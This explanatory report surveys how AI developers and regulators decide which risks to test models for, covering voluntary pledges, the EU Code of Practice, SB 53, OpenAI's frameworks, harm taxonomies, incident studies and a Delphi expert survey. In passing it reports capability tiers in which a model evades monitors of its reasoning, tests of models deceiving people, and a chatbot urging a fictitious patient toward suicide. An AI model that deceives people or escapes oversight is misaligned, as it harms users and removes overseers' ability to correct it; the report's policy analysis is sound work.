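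The signatories did not rank the five areas or define how much testing would count as significant. Medical and legal advice are not among the five. A company could treat wrong medical answers as a societal risk, since bias and discrimination are only examples, but the pledge does not require it to. The closest commitment is to publish which uses a model is and is not suitable for. Amazon, for instance, states in its documentation that its Nova models are not designed to give medical, legal or financial advice, and Wang and colleagues gave it credit for disclosing this. Such a warning takes much less work than a test, but it does not show how often the model gives such advice anyway or how often the advice is wrong.

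### An audit of sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues checked whether the 16 signatories had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. For each company, they collected technical reports, model documentation, policies and blog posts published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

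Two members of the team separately scored all 480 pairings of a company with an indicator, backing each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people scoring by coin toss would agree on about half. The team attributes many of the disagreements to the pledge's vague wording and to differences in how much detail the companies published.

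The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest with four (13%). The average is somewhat inflated because companies that make no image or audio models automatically got full marks for watermarking.

One indicator was whether a company's red-teaming covered all the areas named in the pledge. Ten companies had shown that they did internal or external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got this point. The other eight had published no evidence of full coverage.

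The gaps differed from company to company. Amazon described repeated red-teaming for safety, security, privacy and fairness, but Wang and colleagues found nothing on self-replication or tool use. Microsoft's published testing framework left out self-replication. Nvidia described its red team's target risks in general terms, with too little on weapons or cyber capabilities. Tool use was the only gap that kept Google from scoring the point.

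A point for red-teaming is also weak evidence of how good the testing was. Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the same event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but only five published evaluations of severe risks such as weapons or child safety.

### Google's missing point

Google's result is the most instructive because Google DeepMind had cited the pledge as a guide to its priorities. Wang and colleagues scored Google on the first generation of Gemini, although the company had released Gemini 1.5 by the end of 2024. According to its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google sought outside testers for Gemini Ultra with expertise in areas that included those named in the White House commitments, a US executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, which 29 governments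 agreed to in November 2023. The areas were autonomous replication, weapons risks, cybersecurity and societal risks.

That list contains all five of the pledge's areas except tool use, for which Google lost its point. This is good evidence that the pledge, along with the other two documents, influenced which outsiders tested Gemini.

It is less clear that Google neglected tool use. In its own tests of dangerous capabilities, Google gave the models a command line and set them hacking challenges. It also tested whether agents built on Gemini could acquire resources and whether the models would modify the computer infrastructure around them. A generous scorer might have accepted these as tests of system interaction, but Google presented them as evaluations, and the indicator was about red-teaming.

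The scorers seem to have been easier on Anthropic. Their written explanation for giving it the coverage point mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use, though elsewhere they credit Anthropic with publishing tests of autonomous replication. Google's zero and Anthropic's one may therefore differ partly because of how strictly the scorers read each company's documents.

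Google also tested for harms that the pledge does not name. It studied whether Gemini could persuade or deceive human participants, with mixed results. It also tested medical advice, one of its own policy areas, and reported that medical advice and harassment had the most room for improvement in the models' text answers. Google's own safety policies are a likelier reason for these tests than the pledge. A company that tested only for the harms on the White House list could have missed the weakness in medical advice.

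### Why the audit cannot show what the pledge caused

A zero in the audit means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public document, so the company may have run the test without disclosing it. Secrecy is sometimes sensible, for example when the results would show an attacker which parts of a weapons project a model can help with. The pledge allows companies to withhold dangerous-capability results that they could not responsibly publish.

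Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that companies that make public promises should give public evidence of keeping them. For red-teaming, the argument is stronger than they make it, because the first commitment includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures. They write that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company that secretly tested a covered model for tool use would have broken the disclosure promise in the first commitment, even though it had done the testing it promised.

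The audit also cannot show that the pledge caused companies to run any tests. Researchers would need to know what the same companies tested before July 2023 and what similar companies that never signed tested afterwards. Wang and colleagues have only one set of scores, all for signatories.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that much of the difference between companies existed before the pledge. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The September group had more than 15 months to catch up before the audit, so they suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. A company that already has a red team can promise red-teaming with little extra work. In its technical report, Google cites a paper by Shevlane and colleagues, rather than the pledge, as the background to its tests of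 dangerous capabilities.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each promise and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. On that page, one risk assessment often counts toward several commitments, which makes it even harder to attribute a test to any one of them.

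### Seoul: each company chooses its own severe risks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

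The companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that they also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be unacceptable, and not develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

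Unlike the White House pledge, the company commitments contain no agreed list of risks. The governments at the summit were a little more specific. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with building biological and chemical weapons. Each company could otherwise decide which risks were severe. The promised frameworks did not cover everyday bias because they focused on severe risks.

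Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework both date from 2023, so the Seoul commitments, which called for similar frameworks, cannot have caused either. Any effect of the commitments on developers' priorities would be easier to find among signatories that had no such framework before May 2024.

### The EU's four named risks

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, the EU term for large-scale risks that come from the most capable models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that offers companies one way of meeting these obligations. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Every company that signs it has to assess four named risks:

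- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting

The Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks. They start by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's many examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and concentration of power. Signatories must also consider what they have learned from models already in use, from serious incidents and near misses, and from the EU's AI Office.

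It then examines the nature and sources of each risk on its list. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. A risk is more likely to qualify if it can develop quickly, is hard to reverse, or grows with the number of users.

After a company identifies a systemic risk, it writes scenarios for how the harm could happen and gathers evidence from outside the model, such as incident records and expert interviews. It runs up-to-date model evaluations, including open-ended tests meant to find unexpected behavior, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It also defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk the company identified itself, it can use another standard, but it must use tiers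 for the four named risks.

The drafters consider at least 20 working days appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks, and they normally require independent outside evaluators. Each added risk therefore means more testing and another written justification for the regulator, which gives a company a reason not to identify a fifth. The AI Office can challenge a short list because it has access to the company's full framework and receives a report on each covered model, while the public usually sees only summaries.

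This procedure leaves much to a company's judgement, as the example of wrong medical advice shows. The drafters list public health first among the types of risk, and they count a model's tendency to make things up as a possible source of systemic risk. A very large number of users would be another reason to include medical advice. But weaker models give wrong medical advice too, so a company could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones. OpenAI's "net new" criterion could similarly exclude it. Discrimination could be left out for the same reasons.

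Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a company that refuses to sign has to meet the Act's obligations in some other way. These obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power, from August 2026, to fine companies for breaking them.

### California and the Paris Call

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as the danger that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers incidents in which a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades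 control, but it does not include manipulation or bias.

The law leaves the choice of tests to the companies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that because companies have much of the technical expertise, they design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach should produce more information about what companies test, but it puts less pressure on them than the EU Code does to run any particular evaluation.

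The newest list is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and no longer included the company Sakana AI. Neither document lists Google or Meta as a signatory.

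The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused particularly on cyber misuse, weapons, growing autonomy and misalignment. They count loss of control among the risks from autonomy and misalignment. Developers promised to support independent evaluations "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them wide discretion over when to do so. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks teeth.

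The declaration's signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of material such as test methods and results, but the declaration sets no date for either. If they do both, outside audits like the one by Wang and colleagues would depend less on how each company describes its tests.

The table compares the lists. It leaves out the Seoul commitments, under which each company decides which severe risks to cover.

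| Risk | White House pledge (2023) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Self-replication only | Named | Named | Named |
| Manipulation | Not named | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Bias | Named | An example to consider | Not named | Not named |
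| Medical or legal advice | Not named | Not named, though public health is a type of risk to consider | Not named | Not named |
| Legal force | None | Voluntary way of meeting a binding law | Binding | None |

Only the AI Act and SB 53 are binding, and both are now in force. The companies intended their White House commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments remained in place after the US government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

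Weapons and cyberattacks appear in every column. The 2023 signatories put bias on the same level as weapons. Among the newer lists, the EU Code mentions bias only as an example, and SB 53 and the Paris Call omit it. A developer that took its priorities only from these newer lists would have little reason to test for bias.

### OpenAI before and after the new rules

OpenAI's lists of severe risks are a better test of outside pressure than the 2023 audit, because the company published one before the new rules and one after. The April 2025 list left out persuasion. The EU Code appeared three months later, and SB 53 became law that autumn. In 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI's definition includes influence operations, election interference and other organised campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

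OpenAI says it wrote this second framework to comply with frontier AI laws, including California's and the EU's. Its four categories are the same as the Code's, and its definition of manipulation reuses the Code's phrase about the "strategic distortion" of human behaviour. SB 53 does not cover manipulation, so OpenAI almost certainly added that category because of the EU rules.

OpenAI put manipulation in the document written for regulators but not in the Preparedness Framework, which it kept as the statement of its own approach to the most serious risks. If the company had just changed its mind about persuasion, the change would probably appear in the Framework too. Still, OpenAI could have returned to the subject anyway, since Google DeepMind already had harmful manipulation on its own list in November 2025.

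There is much less evidence that the new rules changed what OpenAI tests. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". The framework has a table of three risk tiers for each of the other categories but none for manipulation. OpenAI also argues that measures such as monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than model evaluations before release.

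An influence operation needs accounts, an audience and a coordinated series of posts. Investigators can sometimes find this pattern in usage records. A laboratory study of single conversations cannot reproduce it. But monitoring starts only when people can already misuse the model, and a company may lose track of a campaign once its text appears on another platform. Companies can also test before release, as Google did when it studied persuasion and deception in the first Gemini models. The Code requires companies both to monitor use and to test before release.

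OpenAI's published position therefore fits poorly with the Code, which requires evaluations and measurable tiers for every named risk. The company may still be meeting its commitment, because the published framework is a summary and the AI Office is entitled to see the full version. That version may contain a tier for manipulation, since the published passage on manipulation refers to "this risk tier" but doesn't give one.

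Two other groups of risks, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, moved up in a similar way. In 2025, they were only Research Categories. The new framework includes much of both under loss of control, which has three tiers. At the second tier, for example, a model can reliably avoid detection, even by people or programs that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

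Nuclear and radiological threats had also been a Research Category and now belong to a named systemic risk. But OpenAI repeats its earlier argument about classified information and still builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats.

In all three cases, the rules changed what OpenAI lists as a systemic risk. The company also published new thresholds for loss of control, but its public documents show little change in testing for manipulation and nuclear threats. Regulators can make a company name a risk by a certain date, but someone still has to develop a convincing threat model and a test that measures the danger. Until then, the company can meet at least part of the requirement by describing its research as unfinished.

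The new rules also changed who maintains the list of risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the governance framework, as it can to the Preparedness Framework, but the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are required. Company lawyers have a strong reason to keep every risk the rules name and less reason to add others.

Google DeepMind's reporting has moved in the same direction. Its November 2025 list had a separate area for machine learning research, but the frontier-safety chapters of its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon cover the Code's four named risks. The Code may explain this, but the two companies may also have learned from each other or drawn the same conclusions from shared research.

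OpenAI's new framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the 2025 Preparedness Framework. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The lower figures mean it covers many smaller attacks and accidents, but they don't help it cover medical advice. Grave injuries spread over thousands of separate conversations could add up to the 2025 threshold, but they would not meet the new one because they are not a single incident.

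## Foresight: mapping harms in advance and asking experts to rank them

Researchers had listed weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation among the dangers of AI years before the EU Code required companies to assess them. Google DeepMind used this kind of foresight to choose its tests. There are four main methods. A taxonomy is an organized list of possible harms. A threat model traces the steps that lead to one of those harms. An impact assessment applies both of these methods to a model that a company plans to release. A use-case exercise identifies who will use the model and for what. Wrong medical advice is a convenient example for all four methods because it requires neither an attacker nor an unusually capable model.

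### One headache, four methods

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by people at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), lists 21 risks in six areas. One risk, under misinformation, is material harm from false or poor information in fields such as medicine and law. In the paper's invented example, a user has a sudden headache, feels faint and sick, sees double, and asks whether their health is at risk. The model answers that they are probably just hungover. The user's symptoms are those of an aneurysm, a weakened blood vessel, and need immediate emergency care. The same entry covers wrong doses and wrong advice about which drugs or weapons a person may legally own.

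The taxonomy gives a tester a name for the harm and a first test question, but the tester still has to work out how a bad answer leads to an injury. Companies in aerospace, defence and health care also build their risk management around such lists, as Abercrombie and colleagues point out in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024).

A threat model breaks this harm into steps. Someone with dangerous symptoms asks the model instead of a doctor, perhaps leaving out the most important symptom. The model misses the emergency, or mentions it only at the end of a long answer. The user believes the answer, goes to bed and reaches hospital too late. Preventing any of these steps prevents the harm. The analyst also asks how much risk the model added, since without it the user might have called an ambulance.

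Nobody in this example intends harm, so methods from safety engineering suit it better than methods for tracking attackers. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes two. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the steps of a process, work out how each could go wrong, and identify the cause and impact of each failure. In system theoretic process analysis, they map the parts of a system and look for harm in how the parts interact. They might find that the model's answer is adequate but the app shows only the first two lines. The tester then knows to check whether the model asks about missing symptoms and puts the warning first.

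An impact assessment estimates how much these harms matter for one planned release. It can use the headings of the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) lists as people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. Suppose a company plans to add speech to its model and offer it in a region with few doctors. Under "people", the assessor would note that many users have nobody else to ask, so a wrong answer does more damage and a right one does more good. Under "data", the assessor would check how much medical text in the local languages was used in training. Under "output", the assessor would note that a spoken answer is harder to go back over than a written one. The assessor might conclude that the company should first test how the model answers spoken medical questions in those languages.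 Weidinger and colleagues left benefits out of their taxonomy, but wrote that a full ethical evaluation has to weigh them against the risks.

Researchers have built software for the last method, and *RiskLens* (2026) describes several of these tools. AHA! uses language models to write examples of how a planned system could harm different groups of people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Farsight works while a developer is building an application. It finds reports of past incidents that resemble the developer's prompt, and lets the developer explore and edit lists of uses, affected people and harms. BLIP collects accounts of undesirable consequences from online articles.

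Given the headache, such a tool might suggest a parent asking on behalf of a child, or a lorry driver deciding whether to finish a shift. A tester can turn each suggestion into a prompt. The tools make it easier to think of more cases, but developers need records of what people actually ask to learn which of these plausible users are common.

### The early lists

Weidinger and colleagues marked each of the 21 risks as "observed" or "anticipated", and the label implied the next step. An observed risk needed a mitigation strategy and tools for testing models against a standard of acceptability, while an anticipated risk needed more analysis to find out how likely it was. As a rule for deciding what to test first, this put wrong medical advice (observed) ahead of cheaper disinformation campaigns (anticipated).

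A risk could be labelled "observed" on thin evidence. For medical advice, the main example was an experiment in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. The chatbot replied, "I think you should". The label therefore indicated that a model could fail in this way, but it did not indicate how many people such failures had hurt.

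They also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it. The less accurate model's errors hurt nobody if nobody acts on its advice, but if a million people act on the more accurate model's advice, 10,000 of them act on an error. Ranking risks by error rate could therefore mislead developers. A developer that stopped testing medical answers once accuracy reached 99% might be stopping just as injuries began to increase.

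The team worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. They left out models that combine language with images or other media, risks specific to particular applications, and risks that would need capabilities several years away. In a conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), they said they had based the anticipated risks on assessments of other language technologies. Such evidence is useful for risks like privacy or stereotypes, but much less so for abilities that no earlier technology had.

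In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues took up many of the risks that the 2021 taxonomy had left out. Their list of extreme risks included cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. They wanted developers to test whether a model could do such things and whether it was inclined to. Their list was easier to turn into tests than the 2021 taxonomy because it named a model's abilities rather than effects on society. Google cited the paper as background to its tests of dangerous capabilities.

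That same year, Weidinger and colleagues proposed evaluating AI at three layers: the model's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its wider effects on society. In the headache example, a study of the first layer tests whether the model recognises an emergency, a study of the second tests whether users then seek help, and a study of the third tests whether more patients arrive at hospital late.

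In *The AI risk repository* (2024), Slattery and colleagues at MIT chose the 2021 taxonomy as the starting point for a much larger collection, partly because other researchers cited it so often. By 2026, they had gathered 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories.

### Did the lists match what happened?

Two studies have compared such lists with recorded incidents. Li and colleagues collected 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). Two of the researchers coded each incident by harm, cause and victim. They started with categories from earlier taxonomies, including those of Weidinger and Abercrombie, and revised these categories as they coded.

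They ended up with 41 kinds of harm, and researchers had already anticipated all but one. They called the new one "overburdening ecosystems" and gave the example of magazines that closed online submissions after a flood of poor AI-generated stories. They concluded that developers had failed to anticipate a plausible use in only six incidents.

The result makes foresight look somewhat better than it is. Abercrombie and colleagues had already tested their taxonomy on reported incidents, and the privacy categories came from a review of 321 other incidents, so the lists contained some hindsight. Broad categories also make it easy to match an incident to a predicted harm. "Impersonation" covers a case in which criminals defrauded a company using a faked video of one of its executives, whether or not anyone had foreseen that method.

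Researchers did less well at predicting how common each harm would be. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of the 499 incidents (about 40%), and much of it involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). In 280 incidents, the system produced something other than text alone, a kind of output the 2021 taxonomy had excluded.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They used a language model to extract the risks that developers mentioned in about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face. They compared these with 967 risks from the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports on AI failures. The table shows what share of each source concerned each of four kinds of harm.

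| Kind of harm | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%), which together made up about half of the recorded incidents. Their clearest omission was malicious use of any kind, which they rarely mentioned even though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that because such harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour, they are hard for researchers to anticipate and even harder for developers.

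The typical card on Hugging Face is weak evidence of how the largest companies, such as Google and OpenAI, plan their tests. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections kept the template's default text. Researchers may list a risk because it is grave, even if they expect it to be rare, so the percentages aren't forecasts, and a gap of five points between their lists and the incidents doesn't show that they misjudged malicious use.

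The incident records are also a poor standard for judging foresight. Journalists report deepfakes of politicians, but they seldom hear about someone who went to bed with a burst aneurysm after asking a chatbot for advice. Both databases treat an incident as a single event, so they miss harms that build up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that definitions of an incident also differ on whether to count potential harm that never happened. The small share of incidents involving overreliance therefore can't show that researchers worried about it too much.

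Li and colleagues' findings about victims matter more for choosing tests. Most incidents hurt people who had not used the system, such as the target of a fake pornographic image. False statements by a model were the most common cause of harm to users. Li and colleagues conclude that capability tests mostly protect users, and that protecting everyone else also requires studying how people use the model. A developer that ran only capability tests could therefore miss most of the harm reported in the news, even if it covered every category in a taxonomy.

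### Asking 272 experts

Incident counts can't rank harms that haven't happened yet, but researchers can ask experts to rank them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such attempt discussed here. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The aim is to let experts learn from one another without deferring to the most senior person.

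The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts considered the 24 categories in the MIT repository but rated severity only where they felt they had relevant knowledge, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Universities employed 102 participants, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, so few raters were likely to be involved in choosing such a company's tests.

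For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels were negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). For physical harm, "substantial" meant up to 99 casualties, "severe" meant up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million. Each level also had descriptions for nine other areas, including financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Financial losses counted as catastrophic from $100 billion.

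If an expert gave the five levels 5, 15, 35, 25 and 20 points, the expected severity would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.4, and the estimated chance of catastrophe would be 20%.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the results for the five risks that scored highest under business as usual. The last column is an assessment of what a developer could learn by testing a single model, and is not from the study.

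| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | What a test of one model can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | Most of the abilities involved |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | Nothing directly |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | How much the model helps an attacker |
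| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | Very little |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% | Accuracy, but not the effect on society |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10% and no risk fell below 5%. Three of the five are in the table: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. The other two were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

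### How much weight the numbers can bear

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They chose 10% as a convenient level for comparison, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. They did not ask the experts for the chance that at least one catastrophe will occur, and adding up the 24 figures would not give it, because one event could count under several risks.

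The panel may also have been too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and these volunteers rated the risks they had chosen to study. In earlier research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Saeri and colleagues still preferred subject experts, because telling 24 technical risks apart requires specialist knowledge. They report that the panel's estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but this is a wide margin, equal to the difference between a 20% chance and a 2% chance.

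A larger problem is that the outcomes described at each level are not equivalent. A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion both count as catastrophic, which implies a value of $100,000 per life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than with one million. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities therefore can't be read as the chance of a million deaths, because some experts may have been thinking of deaths and others of expensive cyberattacks.

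Mean severity is also a poor guide to expected harm, because the scale counts the step from severe to catastrophic the same as the step from negligible to minor. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, with up to 99 casualties, scores 3. A risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic also scores 3, although its expected deaths exceed 500,000. For a developer interested in expected harm, the probabilities of catastrophe, although uncertain, are more useful than the mean scores.

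The order of the top five means little, because only 0.05 of a point separates the first from the fifth and their intervals for catastrophe overlap. When all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, and power centralisation came second with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%.

In the headache example, a wrong answer about an aneurysm fits two of the study's categories equally well. The definition of "false information" includes physical harm to people who act on false beliefs, and the definition of "overreliance and unsafe use" mentions medical emergencies. False information ranked fifth by severity and overreliance ranked twentieth, so a developer could use the study to justify putting medical advice near the top of its list or near the bottom, depending on which category it chose.

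### Ranking tests instead of risks

A developer that tried to divide its testing budget among the top five risks in order would soon have trouble, because testing a model can't measure all of them. It could assess dangerous capabilities with the tests of hacking and laboratory knowledge that companies already use. The risk from competitive dynamics is that companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems. This depends on how several organisations behave, so no set of questions put to a model can measure it. Researchers would learn more by recording how many days testers get before each release, and whether companies cut that time when a rival launches a product.

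Power centralisation is slightly easier to test. A developer could check whether its model would help an official spy on opponents or rig an election. This would cover one route to excessive power, but the study defines power centralisation mainly by who owns powerful AI and who benefits from it. A model that refused every such request could still make its owner extraordinarily powerful.

Saeri and colleagues recognise this limit, writing that safeguards in a model cannot resolve these structural risks, which belong to competition policy, labour protection and other kinds of governance. Yet their experts rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks. Both judgements can be right, because a company can be responsible for a harm that its testers cannot measure. It may have to address that harm through its release schedule or its contracts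 instead.

To rank tests, a developer needs to estimate at least the expected harm from each risk, the chance that a test result would change its decision, and how much harm that change would prevent. Suppose risk X has an expected harm of 10,000 injuries, and a test for it has a 1% chance of leading to a change that prevents a tenth of them. The test would prevent 10 injuries on average. Risk Y has an expected harm of 500 injuries, but its test has a 40% chance of leading to a fix that prevents half of them, so it would prevent 100 on average. If both tests cost the same, the developer should test for Y first, even though X is the far greater risk.

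Medical advice may well resemble Y. Doctors can grade the answers, and a developer can retrain a model that misses emergencies. The Delphi study did not collect the estimates needed for this comparison. Saeri and colleagues say they ranked risks by perceived danger and did not examine whether anyone could reduce them, or at what cost.

Ranking tests in this way could give companies an excuse to neglect grave risks that are hard to test, as could OpenAI's measurability criterion. If the test for a risk is uninformative because nobody has paid to develop it, a high expert ranking is a good reason to fund that research. But more research on testing models won't make competitive dynamics measurable in a model, so for that risk the ranking is an argument for regulation or agreements between companies.

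Comparing the two scenarios hints at where action might help. With mitigations, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%, and by about two fifths for power centralisation, from 18% to 11%. They may therefore consider racing easier to restrain than concentrated power. Saeri and colleagues are cautious about such readings because they described the mitigations only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different ones. They also can't tell whether a large drop means that a risk is easy to reduce or that its rating started high.

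### Sorting by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) proposes choosing a response to each risk instead of ranking it, which avoids some of these difficulties. Its contributors came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and from universities and other organisations in several countries. Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Ó hÉigeartaigh is also one of the Delphi study's many co-authors, so the two projects are not completely independent.

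The report's authors judge each situation on two dimensions. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it can spread and how little time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it. Together they give four typical situations:

- Urgent, with fairly local effects: respond quickly and contain the harm, for instance by sharing reports of a new scam between platforms.
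- Slow to build up, with widespread effects: monitor over the long term and adjust, as with changes in employment or education.
- Urgent, with effects that could be widespread and hard to reverse: test for dangerous capabilities and carry out red-teaming before release, and keep ways to take control or shut the system down.
- Less urgent, local and easy to correct: use routine quality checks, human review and user feedback.

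Only the third situation calls for tests before release. That makes the scheme more useful than a single ranking for risks such as power centralisation, which a government can monitor for years even though no developer can test for it. Two cases in the same category can also be treated differently. A language model that helps write scam emails needs a fast response after release, while one that helps design a pathogen needs testing beforehand.

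The scheme sets no numerical thresholds, so two people could place the same risk in different groups. Urgency also combines factors that can conflict. No AI-designed pathogen has caused an epidemic, which suggests low urgency, but if one did spread, there might be hardly any time to intervene, which suggests high urgency. The report's executive summary avoids this problem by recommending tests wherever consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, without mentioning urgency. This rule seems better, because a developer that waits for signs of urgency may have already released the model by the time they appear.

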